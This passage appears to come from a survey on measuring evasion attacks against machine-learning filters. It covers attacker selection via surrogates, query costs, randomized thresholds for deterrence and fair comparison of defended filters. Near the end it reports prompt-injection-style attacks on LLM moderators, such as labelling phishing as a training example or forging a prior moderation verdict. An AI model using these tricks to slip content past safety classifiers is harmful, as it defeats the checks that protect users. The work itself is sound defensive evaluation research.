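| Share of each group in the right pile | Undefended: attempt rate | Undefended: per attempt | Defended: attempt rate | Defended: per attempt | Defended: per opportunity |
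|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| 90% | 74% | 88% | 26% | 69% | 18% |
| 80% | 100% | 76% | 32% | 53% | 17% |
| 70% | 100% | 76% | 0% | undefined | 0% |

If the surrogate sorts attacks perfectly, the defence appears to raise the success rate per attempt from 90% to 95%. If it misclassifies 10% of the good attacks and 10% of the poor ones, the measured rate falls from 88% to 69%. The drop is this large because poor attacks outnumber good ones by four to one against the defended filter, so the surrogate selects 80 poor attacks along with 180 good ones.

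At 80%, the surrogate is no longer any use against the undefended filter. Even the pile marked "poor" contains enough good attacks to succeed 55% of the time, so the intruder launches everything. At 70%, the pile marked "good" succeeds only 41% of the time against the defended filter, so the intruder launches nothing, although 200 attacks would almost certainly have worked. An attacker's uncertainty can therefore protect a filter, but only until the attacker finds a better surrogate.

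A surrogate can rank attacks in the wrong order or score them all too high or too low. Ranking errors lower the curve. Uniformly high scores don't change the curve, but they lead the attacker to choose the wrong point on it and launch too many attacks. Rabanser and Papernot argue that rescaling a classifier's scores does little to bring it closer to the perfect curve, because rescaling rarely changes their order. An attacker can likewise correct the cut-off with a few real verdicts, but needs a better surrogate to correct the order.

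Their analysis also suggests four sources of attacker error. Some outcomes are unpredictable because the filter makes random choices or because of other randomness. The surrogate may be too simple. The calibration set may be too small, since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and halving it takes four times as many. The owner may also have retrained the filter since the attacker built the surrogate.

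### How well attackers can predict success

The best evidence that attackers can select well comes from image classifiers. Levy and colleagues tested 25 pairings of surrogate and target designs on each of four image collections. With a standard many-step attack, the average success rates for two of the collections were:

| Attacks launched | ImageNet photographs | Road signs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 13% |
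| Top 20% by score | 88% | 35% |
| Top 10% | 95% | 45% |
| Top 5% | 98% | 59% |

On the ImageNet photographs, choosing images by score could raise an attack's chance of success from one in three to near certainty. But an attacker who launched only the top-scoring 5% would get fewer than 5% of all the images through, compared with 33% by launching everything.

The results for road signs look much weaker, partly because so few attacks worked. In one pairing, only 1% succeeded. The scores placed all the successful attacks in the top 5%, so 20% of the attacks in that group succeeded, the highest rate possible for a group that size.

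These experiments probably favour the attacker. The ImageNet models were standard pretrained ones, so the surrogates and the target were most likely trained on the same photographs. Unlike malware, the altered images didn't have to do anything after fooling the target. The attacker also needed several surrogates, because scores from only one helped in just 45 of the 100 pairings, and then only for choosing the single best image.

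Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, are more pessimistic. They point out that earlier studies had estimated what share of attacks transfers, typically 30 to 70%, but not which ones. Someone trying to fool an airport's face recognition system needs to know whether one particular disguise will work. As Levy and colleagues acknowledge, Katzir and Elovici found it hard to predict whether a particular attack would transfer, even when the surrogate and the target differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

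The two findings are compatible. An attacker with 1,000 interchangeable opportunities can attempt only the 50 most promising, but one who has to fool a particular camera can only choose a better disguise or not attack. Levy and colleagues found that choosing among disguises for a single image helped less than choosing among images.

How well the surrogates match the defence also matters. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, attacked an image classifier that had been trained to resist altered images. They ordered 1,000 candidate attacks by how many surrogates each one fooled and how few steps it took to fool them, then tried them in that order:

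| Surrogates | Tries for 10 successes | Tries for 50 successes | Success rate over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary models | 20.4 | 218.2 | about 10% |
| Two models trained to resist attack | 11.8 | 63.8 | about 41% |

In random order, the attacks built on ordinary models needed 100.8 tries for ten successes and 496.6 for 50. Ordering them raised the success rate for the first ten from 10% to 49%, but by the fiftieth success the rate had dropped to 23%. With the better-matched surrogates, the rate at that point was still 78%. A tester who gives the attacker only ordinary surrogates will make a defended filter look safer than it is, both because fewer attacks work and because the attacker can't tell which ones will.

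Ordering did not always help. On ImageNet, where the attacker had to obtain one particular wrong label, only about 3% of attacks transferred directly. The first success took 28 tries on average, while random order would have taken about 25.

*REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware detector evasion, shows that evading one surrogate is weak evidence that malware will evade the target. When the target had a different design from the surrogate, only 44.7% of the malware disguised using the surrogate alone evaded the target. Attackers who could adapt the disguise using up to 20 queries to the target succeeded with 87.4% of the malware, and their success rate passed that of the surrogate-only attack after about two queries.

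The gap is even wider for detectors of faked images. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that attacks made with one of the methods on a single surrogate fooled a target 7% of the time on average. When an image counted as evaded if the version from any of the surrogates worked, the success rate for the median target was 97%. Nearly every image therefore had a version that worked, but the 97% is an upper limit because an attacker would need feedback from the target to find that version.

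A good surrogate is hard to recognise in advance. *Breaking the Black Box* (2026) warns that a surrogate can agree with a commercial antivirus program on most files without having learned which bytes make the difference between "malicious" and "harmless". Conversely, an inaccurate surrogate can still pick good attacks, as Sethi and colleagues' surrogate did. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended image classifiers by how well they resisted attack and found that the more resistant ones were not reliably better surrogates. A tester should therefore judge a surrogate by how well its scores predict which disguised attacks pass, because that is what the attacker needs from it.

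### Paying for better predictions

An attacker can improve the predictions by querying the real filter. In the second stage of their attack, Suya and colleagues used the target's scores to choose which remaining images to work on. Finding ten more successes took about 1,250 queries, compared with about 3,470 when they relied on the surrogates and 26,340 when they chose images in random order. But many queries to a real filter contain something it is meant to catch.

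Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that such queries are far more expensive than harmless ones, since they can get an account suspended. They write the cost as:

cost = all queries × basic cost per query + flagged queries × extra cost per flagged query

In tests of attacks that see only the target's verdicts, the target flagged about half or more of the queries. RayS, one of these attacks, needed a median of 328 queries to disguise an image within a set limit, and the target flagged 244 of them. HopSkipJump needed 3,591, and the target flagged 1,789. If a website closed an account at the first flagged image and a new account cost $1, disguising one image would cost about $244 with RayS and $1,789 with HopSkipJump.

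Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned the attacks so that fewer queries would be flagged. These attacks repeatedly search for the point at which a changed image stops being flagged. A binary search is quick, but many of its queries are flagged. The redesigned search starts with an image that the target accepts and moves in small steps until the target flags one, so each search produces only one flagged query. This cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3 but required more unflagged ones.

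*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) argues that the stealthiest attacks make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which can make them more expensive overall even if each query costs little. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting total and flagged queries separately, so that readers can decide how much weight to give each.

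In a test with abstention, a flagged query that carries the attack counts as a failed attempt, even if the attacker meant it only as a trial. Suppose the intruder facing the defended filter makes 20 flagged trials before launching the 200 best attacks, of which 190 succeed. The success rate per attempt is 190 out of 220, or 86%, instead of 95%. If the first detection ends the campaign, a flagged trial ends it before the intruder has launched any of those attacks, so the intruder has to rely on surrogates alone.

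## Filters designed to make attacking unprofitable

An attacker who can't tell which attacks will pass a filter may hold back even some that would. The filter's owner can use this by making the filter harder to predict. Such a filter catches some attacks and deters others, because attackers who face a high enough chance of detection launch weaker attacks or none.

### Why a random threshold is harder to exploit

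*Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) uses the example of an intruder who guesses passwords to get into a server. The intruder chooses how many passwords to try per second, and the server's owner chooses how many login attempts per second trigger an inspection. A high threshold lets the intruder guess quickly, while a low one makes staff inspect people who have merely forgotten their passwords.

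A fixed threshold invites attacks just below it. If the detector ignores anything up to ten attempts per second, an intruder who knows this will make ten. Suppose the owner instead switches at random between a threshold of ten and a threshold of two, and the intruder knows the odds but not which threshold is in use. In this invented example, each attempt per second is worth 1 unit to the intruder, and a blocked address costs 5:

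| How often the owner uses the threshold of two | Payoff from ten attempts per second | Payoff from two attempts per second | Intruder's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 2 | Ten |
| 50% of the time | 2.5 | 2 | Ten |
| 60% of the time | 1 | 2 | Two |

When the owner uses the low threshold 60% of the time, the intruder slows to two attempts per second. The owner still uses the high threshold the other 40% of the time, so staff inspect fewer harmless users than they would under a permanent threshold of two.

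The attack success rate doesn't show this improvement. The detector misses every attack in both the first and last rows, so the rate is 100% in each, even though the attack in the last row is only a fifth as strong.

### How likely detection has to be

To stop the attacks altogether, the owner has to make every strength of attack unprofitable. Let D(t) be the chance that the filter catches an attack of strength t, r(t) the reward if the attack gets through, and L the penalty if it doesn't. If launching is free, the break-even rule means that attacking doesn't pay when:

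D(t) ≥ r(t) / [r(t) + L]

The right-hand side is 100% minus the attacker's break-even success rate. If the condition fails at even one strength, the attacker can attack at that strength. If L is zero, the right-hand side is 100%, so a filter that ever misses an attack cannot deter someone who loses nothing when caught.

Lisý and colleagues work through a case in which an attack's strength, t, runs from 0 to 1, the reward is 1 + t and the penalty is 1. To make an attack of strength t unprofitable, the filter must catch it with probability at least (1 + t)/(2 + t), which is 1/2 at t = 0 and 3/5 at t = 0.5. A threshold of t flags a share 1 − t of harmless events, so a threshold of 0 flags everything. Any threshold up to 0.5 catches all the attackers who don't adapt to the filter.

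The cheapest way to deter the attackers who do adapt is to use a threshold of 0 half the time, thresholds between 0 and 0.5 a tenth of the time, and a threshold of 0.5 the remaining 40%. The filter then catches 60% of attacks of strength 0.5, which earn 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 0 on average, and it catches every stronger attack. (An attacker who expects exactly zero has no reason to attack or to abstain, so a cautious owner would make detection slightly more likely.)

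In this case, flagging every harmless event costs the owner 1 unit, and missing every adaptive attack costs 2. The owner's options compare as follows:

| Threshold | Harmless events flagged | Do adaptive attackers attack? | Owner's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 50% | Yes, and all succeed | 2.50 |
| Always 0 | 100% | No | 1.00 |
| 0 for 60% of the time, 0.5 for 40% | 80% | No | 0.80 |
| Best random mix | 78% | No | 0.78 |

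Deterrence cuts the cost by more than two-thirds compared with a fixed threshold of 0.5, but it raises the share of harmless events flagged from 50% to 78%. Lisý and colleagues use this case to prove that the best mix can require infinitely many thresholds, though two achieve nearly the same result here, as the table shows.

### Random thresholds on real detection curves

Lisý and colleagues also tested the idea on ROC curves from a real intrusion detection system, including the curves for its detectors of password guessing and Skype supernodes (computers that relayed traffic for other Skype users). They chose the payoffs themselves. An attacker gained up to 10 units for an undetected attack, depending on its strength, and lost 2 for a detected one, while the owner lost 15 for each false positive. Half of the attackers adapted to the filter.

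The results depend on what the attacker knows. If the owner settles on the odds first and the attacker learns them, game theorists call the outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium. If both sides choose without seeing the other's choice, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. Across 34 detection curves, random thresholds reduced the owner's expected cost by this much compared with the best fixed threshold:

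| | Average saving | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows the odds | 15% | 5 to 20% |
| Both sides choose without seeing the other's choice | 9% | 0.5 to 14% |

The filter's owner does better when the attacker knows the odds, because the attacker then settles for a weak attack. When neither side commits in advance, the attacker must also be unpredictable and sometimes attacks at full strength.

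Attackers seldom stopped altogether, so most of the saving came from weaker attacks. In one case, attackers who knew the odds of each threshold being used attacked with less than half the strength they would have used against the best fixed threshold. They kept their attacks at the lowest threshold in use, so the detector never caught them, and the success rate was again 100% with and without the defence.

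A larger penalty could stop the attacks. In an experiment with two thresholds, the attacker gave up once the penalty reached 5, provided the owner used the lower threshold often enough. By the condition above, deterring an attack worth 10 requires an 83% chance of detection when the penalty is 2, but only 67% when it is 5.

False positives are a serious drawback. In the case where attacks lost more than half their strength, the owner spent 13.5% of the time at a threshold that flagged almost 80% of harmless events. That adds nearly 11 percentage points to the average false positive rate. A network with a million connections a day would average more than 100,000 extra false alarms a day. The reported savings already include the cost of false positives, but they are calculated as if the owner could always pay for more inspections. A team that can inspect only a few hundred alarms a day could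 not run this filter.

Lisý and colleagues point out that a standard way of improving an ROC curve works only if the attacks stay the same. If the curve dips between two operating points, the filter's owner can switch at random between them and get a better average detection rate than the point in the dip provides. But a rational attacker will choose an attack suited to one of the two thresholds, so the average measured on old attacks no longer applies.

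### When the success rate reflects only the attacker's costs

An owner can also choose between whole models at random. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* considers an owner with two models. The undefended one is more accurate on ordinary inputs, and the defended one is more accurate on attacked inputs (its "robust accuracy"). The attacker decides whether to attack. Take these invented numbers:

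| | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy on attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 98% | 20% |
| Defended model | 95% | 70% |

Suppose an attacker breaks even when 50% of attacks succeed. Attacks succeed 80% of the time against the undefended model, so attacking is profitable. The owner switches to the defended model, where only 30% succeed, and the attacker stops. With no attacks to resist, the owner switches back to gain three points of accuracy, and the attacks resume.

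This cycle ends only if both sides randomise. The owner has to mix the models so that attacking exactly breaks even:

share of time on the undefended model = (0.7 − 1 + 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 40%

The success rate is then 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. The attacker, in turn, has to attack just often enough that the two models are equally accurate overall:

share of inputs attacked = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.5) = 5.7%

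Here the defended model loses 0.03 in accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains 0.5 on attacked ones. This equilibrium exists only if the attacker controls more than 5.7% of inputs. An attacker who controls 10% launches 57% of the available attacks and succeeds on 28% of all opportunities.

At this equilibrium, the success rate per attempt always equals the attacker's break-even rate, however good the models are:

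| Case | Time on the undefended model | Success rate per attempt | Inputs attacked | Inputs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 40% | 50% | 5.7% | 93.6% |
| Defended model's robust accuracy rises to 90% | 57% | 50% | 4.1% | 94.8% |
| Break-even rate rises to 60% | 60% | 60% | 5.7% | 93.6% |

A much better defended model leaves the success rate at 50%, but it reduces the number of attacks and improves overall accuracy. Increasing the attacker's break-even rate, for example through heavier penalties, raises the success rate to 60%, because the owner can then use the undefended model more often. Overall accuracy stays the same. Someone who looked only at the success rate would miss the improvement from the first change and think the second had made things worse.

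The owner could do better by committing in advance to a mix of the two models, as in the experiments with random thresholds. Using the defended model slightly more than 60% of the time brings the success rate just below 50%, so a rational attacker who knows this doesn't attack. About 96.2% of inputs then get the right label, compared with 93.6% at the equilibrium and 95% for an owner who always uses the defended model. But the owner has to keep to the mix once the attacks stop, despite the temptation to switch to the undefended model.

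*When Should You Defend Your Classifier* doubts that mixed equilibria matter much in practice, partly because they are so unstable. If the owner in the example used the undefended model 41% of the time instead of 40%, attacks would succeed 50.5% of the time, and the attacker would always attack. A mixed equilibrium also requires the break-even rate to lie between the attack success rates against the two models, here 30% and 80%. A bulk spammer with a break-even rate near zero attacks whichever model is running, so the success rate then depends on the quality of the model.

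### How a weak detector can increase hacking

Intrusion detectors often only raise alarms, leaving people to decide which users to investigate. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2002), in *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*, modelled a firm that can inspect users with or without a detector to guide it. They found that a detector can deter hackers but in some cases leads to more hacking.

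An invented example shows how. A hacker gains 60 units from an intrusion, even if the firm later discovers it, and pays a penalty of 100 on discovery. Hacking therefore breaks even when the firm discovers 60% of intrusions. An inspection costs the firm 1 unit and recovers 10 if it finds an intrusion, so inspecting a user is worthwhile only if there is at least a 10% chance that the user is a hacker. A quarter of users would hack if it paid. At equilibrium:

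| Detector | Whom the firm inspects | Users who hack | Intrusions the firm discovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of all users | 10% | 60% |
| Detects 90% of intrusions, flags 10% of harmless users | 67% of flagged users | 1.2% | 60% |
| Detects 55% of intrusions, flags 10% of harmless users | All flagged users and 11% of the rest | 18% | 60% |

With the good detector, one in ten flagged users is a hacker even when only 1.2% of users hack, so inspections remain worthwhile and keep hacking rare.

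The weak detector flags only 55% of intrusions. Inspecting every flagged user is not enough to make hacking unprofitable, so the firm also has to inspect some unflagged users. These users are less likely than average to be hackers, so inspecting them is worth the cost only once hacking becomes more common. Hacking therefore rises to 18%, almost twice the rate without a detector.

In all three cases, 40% of intrusions go undiscovered, so the success rate is the same even though one detector nearly eliminated hacking and the other nearly doubled it. The firm would see the difference in the attempt rate, if it could measure that rate.

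*The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (2005) similarly reports that a detector benefits a firm only if its detection rate exceeds a critical value, which depends on the hacker's gains and costs and is 60% in the example above. The benefit comes from greater deterrence rather than from better detection itself. A firm that chooses the best operating point for its circumstances is never worse off with the detector. In the example, lowering the weak detector's threshold until it flagged more than 60% of intrusions might be enough, if it did not also flag too many harmless users.

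### Switching at random between two filters

Randomness can also make it harder for an attacker to copy a filter. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) studied when an owner with two filters should switch between them at random. They found that the owner should use each filter half the time against a targeted attack, such as a spear phishing email to one employee, even if one filter is more accurate, but should usually use only the more accurate filter against indiscriminate attacks such as ordinary spam.

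In their model of a targeted attack, the attacker prepares an input that is certain to pass one of the filters. If the owner happens to be using the other filter, the input still passes unless the two filters disagree about it. With even odds:

success rate = 1 − (share of inputs on which the filters disagree) / 2

If the filters disagree on 40% of inputs, the success rate is 80%. Using one of them 70% of the time would raise it to 88%, because the attacker would prepare for that one. Accuracy on ordinary mail doesn't affect these rates because the attacker always finds an input that the targeted filter gets wrong.

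Good filters rarely disagree that much. Two filters that each mislabel 2% of messages can disagree on at most 4%, so switching between them lowers the success rate from 100% to 98% at best. To deter an attacker with a 98% chance of success, the penalty would have to be about 49 times the reward. Vorobeychik and Li note the implication that an owner should pick two filters that differ as much as possible, however inaccurate they are, a strategy they call "clearly unreasonable in practice".

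Their experiments on the Enron emails point to the same problem. They trained two filters on separate halves of the features and had an attacker try to copy the combination. Switching between the filters at random made the copy less accurate, but the advantage faded as the filters got more training data, probably because they became more alike. An attacker who can find a message that passes both filters gets through every time, whatever the odds of each filter being used.

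With indiscriminate attacks, the attacker can't tailor each message to one filter, so the defender gains less from randomising to hide which one is in use. Vorobeychik and Li found exceptions, mainly where one filter is much easier to manipulate than the other. They also assume that the attacker faces no penalty and always attacks, so their advice against randomising leaves out any deterrent effect it might have.

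### Flagging more often where the attacker gains more

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, looked for the best possible filter by letting its owner label inputs with any rule or random mix of rules. They proved that the owner loses nothing by using only rules that estimate how much an attacker would gain from the observed behaviour and flag it if the gain reaches a threshold. The owner picks the threshold at random.

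In one of their examples, an attacker can access a server up to 100 times, gains 1 unit from each access, and loses 120 units if detected. The owner picks the detection threshold at random, and each threshold in the range the owner uses has a probability of 1/120. Within that range, one more access raises the chance of detection by 1/120, so the attacker's expected loss rises by 120 × 1/120 = 1 unit, which equals the gain from the access. The attacker therefore has no reason to prefer one level of activity in that range to another.

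The attacker's best strategy is to imitate normal users, but only at the more profitable levels of activity. In this example, the owner loses 140 for each false alarm and gains 120 for each attacker caught. Over most of the range, each level of activity has seven attackers for every six normal users. Flagging all 13 would gain the owner 7 × 120 = 840 and lose 6 × 140 = 840, so the owner gains nothing by flagging more or fewer of them.

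Dritsoula and colleagues also examined the effect of the owner adding a second feature, the share of a user's connections that fail, which tends to be high for someone scanning a network for weaknesses. The owner gained most while the attacker was unaware of the new feature. Once the attacker adapted, the owner lost much of that gain but still did better than with one feature. A test that used only the old attacks would have overstated the feature's value.

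This model doesn't fit ordinary spam filtering, as Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes the attacker keeps the reward even when the filter detects the attack. It suits malicious apps, which may earn money for some time before an app store removes them.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, removed this restriction and allowed for several types of attacker with different rewards and penalties. The owner decides how much each type may gain on average. For a single type, the best chance of flagging an input is:

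chance of flagging = (reward − tolerated gain) / (reward + penalty)

or zero if the reward is smaller than the tolerated gain. If the owner tolerates no gain at all, this becomes the no-attack condition from earlier. With several types, the owner calculates the chance for each and uses the highest. Suppose an attack is worth 10 units both to an outsider, who loses 10 if caught, and to an employee, who loses 90. Deterring the employee alone takes a 10% chance of flagging, but deterring both takes 50%.

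Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the formula with 284,807 card payments that European cardholders made in September 2013. A fraudster gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and loses nothing if the bank blocks it. With no penalty, the bank can't deter fraud completely, but it can limit what a fraudster gains. If it tolerates an average gain of €70, the formula gives:

| Amount of the fraudulent payment | Chance of flagging | Attack success rate | Fraudster's average gain |
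|---|---|---|---|
| €70 | 0% | 100% | €70 |
| €140 | 50% | 50% | €70 |
| €350 | 80% | 20% | €70 |
| €700 | 90% | 10% | €70 |

The success rate can range from 10% to 100%, depending on which amounts fraudsters choose, while the average loss per attempt stays at €70. Anyone testing such a filter should therefore report the loss per attempt as well as the success rate.

How much gain the bank tolerates depends on the cost of false alarms. When blocking a genuine payment cost the bank 0.6% of the payment's value, Roussillon and Loiseau's filter flagged payments of €700 about 90% of the time. At a cost of 7.4%, it flagged them about 10% of the time, which corresponds to a tolerated gain of about €630.

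### Whether real attackers would be deterred

All these designs require the owner to know, at least roughly, what attackers gain and lose. In the worked case with a reward of 1 + t, the owner assumed a penalty of 1 and caught 60% of attacks of strength 0.5. If the real penalty is only 0.2, such an attack earns 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48 on average, so the attacker launches it. To deter these attacks, the owner would have to catch 88% of them. An owner who underestimates the penalty flags more harmless events than necessary.

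With Roussillon and Loiseau's method, the owner can train the filter on labelled examples without knowing how common attacks are or what normal behaviour looks like in general. But the training still requires the attacker's reward and penalty for each example.

The penalty is the weakest assumption for most online crime. Cavusoglu and colleagues include prosecution and social humiliation in the penalty, and employees have reason to fear these but most outsiders do not. In a related paper, *Optimal Design of Information Technology Security Architecture*, Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Mishra (2002) say that the value of any security control depends critically on the legal penalties that back it up.

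A defender can close accounts or block addresses without going to court, but this also punishes harmless users unless someone checks each flagged case first. A filter with random thresholds may have to give most harmless events some chance of being flagged, in which case it can't close an account at every flag.

To be deterred, attackers also have to know that the odds are against them. An owner who keeps the randomization secret may catch some attackers by surprise but will deter few until they learn from experience. The owner should therefore publish the odds, or let attackers discover them, but hide the current threshold. If attackers can find that threshold with harmless test inputs, the filter in effect has a fixed threshold again.

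Some attackers won't respond to the odds, for example because they run an automated script. If the attackers in the worked case ignored the random threshold and launched the weakest attacks anyway, about half would get through. The owner's cost would rise from 0.78 to about 1.78, still below the 2.50 for a fixed threshold of 0.5 but above the 1.00 for flagging everything.

In Dritsoula and colleagues' model, the owner's best random mix also minimises the worst loss that any attacker could cause, rational or not. They add that an owner might do better still by first using simpler methods to catch predictable attackers, then using the random filter against the rest.

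## Comparing a defended filter with an undefended one

A defence against evasion helps if it lets fewer attacks past the filter without blocking too much harmless mail or traffic. But attack success rates for the defended and undefended filters can differ for reasons unrelated to the defence. The tester may have counted different attacks for each filter, run the filters at different thresholds, or attacked one of them more skilfully. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which AI system is safer rest on "apples-to-oranges" comparisons of attack success rates.

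### Rules for a fair comparison

1. Give both filters the same opportunities, and divide by all of them.
2. Set both filters to the same false positive rate.
3. Design an attack against each filter, with the same attack budget.
4. Compare the results message by message, and give a confidence interval for the difference.
5. Report the attempt rate beside the success rate per attempt and the success rate per opportunity.

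Software for testing filters often breaks the rule about opportunities without the tester noticing. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) sorts attacks into successful, failed and "skipped", and leaves the skipped ones out of the success rate. An attack is typically skipped because the filter had already mislabelled the original email. Skipping is very different from abstention, because a real attacker would send the original email and it would get through.

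Suppose an undefended filter misses 100 of 1,000 unaltered messages, and attackers disguise the other 900 and get 450 of them past it. A defended filter misses 300 unaltered messages, and attackers disguise the other 700 and get 280 of them past it. The success rate among disguised messages falls from 50% to 40%. Over all 1,000 messages, it rises from 55% to 58%, so the defended filter performs slightly worse.

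The two filters must be compared at the same false positive rate, because any filter can stop more attacks by flagging more of everything. Suppose an undefended filter passes 60% of disguised messages at a false positive rate of 0.5%, and a defended filter passes 50% at 2%. If the undefended filter would pass only 45% at 2%, the owner would do better to keep it and lower its threshold. Matching the rates requires a large sample of legitimate mail. With ten false positives in 2,000 legitimate messages, the measured rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.9%.

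An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defence being tested. Running the old attack on the new filter shows only whether that attack transfers. A tester can fill in a table like this one, with invented results at equal false positive rates:

| Attack | Passes the undefended filter | Passes the defended filter |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 10% | 12% |
| Disguise designed against the undefended filter | 60% | 20% |
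| Disguise designed against the defended filter | 35% | 50% |

The attack success rates to compare are 60% and 50%. A tester who ran only the old disguise would have reported a fall from 60% to 20%.

Running the same list of attacks on every system is a useful start, but the choice of list can decide the result. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested several systems on phishing emails. One attack added a sentence calling the email a training example. It got nothing past a system called JEV, but it made Llama Guard 3, a model built to classify unsafe content, miss 62% of the phishing it had caught before. A different attack, a forged verdict made to look like it came from an earlier moderation step, made JEV miss 24% of the phishing it had caught before.

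The rule about attempts follows from the earlier example of 1,000 opportunities, where the defence cut undetected attacks by almost three-quarters while the success rate per attempt rose. A tester should give the attacker the same break-even rate against both filters but let the attacker predict outcomes separately for each. The attacker will then launch different attacks against each filter, so only the success rates per opportunity, not those per attempt, compare the filters on the same set of opportunities.

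### Comparing the filters message by message

Suppose a tester disguises 100 messages for each filter, and 60 pass the undefended filter while 50 pass the defended one. The results for each message might be:

| | Passes the defended filter | Blocked by the defended filter |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the undefended filter | 48 | 12 |
| Blocked by the undefended filter | 2 | 38 |

The 86 messages with the same outcome on both filters do not affect the difference between them. It comes entirely from the 12 messages that only the defence stopped and the two that only the defence let through. If b and c are these two counts and n is the number of messages, then:

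difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n

The difference is 10 percentage points and the standard error is 3.6, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 17 points. If the tester had treated the paired results as two separate samples, the interval would have run from −4 to 24 points, and the defence might have seemed to have no effect.

The tester pairs results by original message. The attacker can disguise that message differently for each filter, because each disguise should suit the filter it has to pass. If the attacker withholds a message from one filter, it counts as not getting through that filter. A tester who makes ten disguises from each of 100 originals should calculate the confidence interval using 100 independent originals, not 1,000.

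Many tests are too small to support a ranking. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier warnings that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, JEV flagged only 62 of the 100 phishing emails before any attack, and the researchers measured attack success rates against it over those 62. The intervals for two of the strongest attacks were 18 to 40% and 15 to 35%. The attacks may still differ in strength even though these intervals overlap. Both used the same emails, so a paired comparison might have detected a difference.

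A confidence interval accounts only for the random selection of test messages. If the attack was weak, a larger test narrows the interval, but the measured success rate is still lower than a stronger attack would achieve.

### A forest that uses different trees for each message

Yang and Chen tried to make random forests harder to evade. In an ordinary forest of 100 trees trained on Spambase, nine of the 57 features each appeared in at least 80 trees, so a spammer could change the forest's vote by changing a few of those features. Yang and Chen's training method made the trees less likely to use features that an attacker could exploit, which spread the decisions over more features. They also grouped trees that relied on similar features. For each message, the filter picked a few trees at random from every group, which on Spambase meant five trees from each of ten groups.

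The simulated attacker first probes the filter with 50 malicious messages. If the filter rejects a message, the attacker replaces one randomly chosen feature with its average value in harmless messages and resubmits, repeating this until the message passes. The attacker records which feature was changed last in each message, then ranks the features by how often each was last. In the attack itself, the attacker changes features in that order and stops as soon as the message passes.

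| | Ordinary forest | Randomised forest |
|---|---|---|
| Spambase: success rate with up to four features altered | 64% | 35% |
| Kyoto traffic: success rate with up to three features altered | 95% | 55% |
| Spambase: average number of features altered, with no limit | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| Kyoto traffic: average number of features altered, with no limit | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The comparison satisfies some of the rules. Both forests faced malicious inputs from the same data, and the attacker probed each forest separately, so the order of changes suited the forest under attack. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the result. Each run on Spambase attacked about 270 spam messages, so a 29-point difference in one run would have a margin of error of about 8 points, even without pairing. However, the attacks in a run all use the same ranking of features, so they succeed or fail together more than independent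 attacks would. Yang and Chen averaged 20 runs but did not report how much the runs varied.

They simulated attackers with complete and incomplete knowledge, but don't say which kind achieved the 64% and 35%, or the 95% and 55%. This matters because every filter did worse against attackers with complete knowledge. Even those attackers use their knowledge only to probe more messages, including those in the final attack, whereas someone who actually had the trees could work out the best changes for each message.

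Yang and Chen say only that every filter's false positive rate was below 10%, so one forest could have had a rate of 2% and the other 9%. Lowd and Meek's filters became more vulnerable when the false positive rate fell from 10% to 5%, so a gap like that could explain some of the improvement or hide some of it. The two forests did catch similar shares of unaltered attacks.

A bigger problem is that the simulated attacker never retries a failed message, although the randomised forest might pass it with different trees. Depending on how the chance of success varies between messages, three rounds of the four changes could leave the success rate at 35% or raise it as high as 1 − 0.65³ = 73%, above the 64% against the ordinary forest.

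A more adaptive attacker could also send each version several times during probing to learn which changes improve its average chance of evasion across many draws of trees. Yang and Chen tried other strategies, including one that made whichever change removed the most votes for "malicious", and found that random probing worked better. The 35% is therefore the success rate of the best attack they tried, and a better one may exist.

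They launched every attack, so their results do not show whether the defence would deter anyone, but the average number of altered features gives some indication. An attacker who has to submit each version to the real filter gets one message blocked for every feature changed, which means an average of 4.1 blocked messages per success against the ordinary forest and 8.9 against the randomised one. Suppose a spammer earns 1 unit per delivered message, loses 0.2 for each blocked one and keeps going until every message passes. The spammer would make an average profit of 1 − 4.1 × 0.2 = 0.18 units per delivered message against the ordinary forest, but lose an average of 0.78 against the randomised one. This spammer would attack only the ordinary forest, even though every message would eventually get through either filter.

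### A filter that expects the disguise

In *Adversarial classification* (2004), the earlier of two papers with that title, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues built a spam filter that predicts how a rational spammer would alter messages. For each incoming message, the filter identifies the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it and adds up their probabilities. A message padded with harmless words therefore looks suspicious if the spammer would have turned many spam messages into it.

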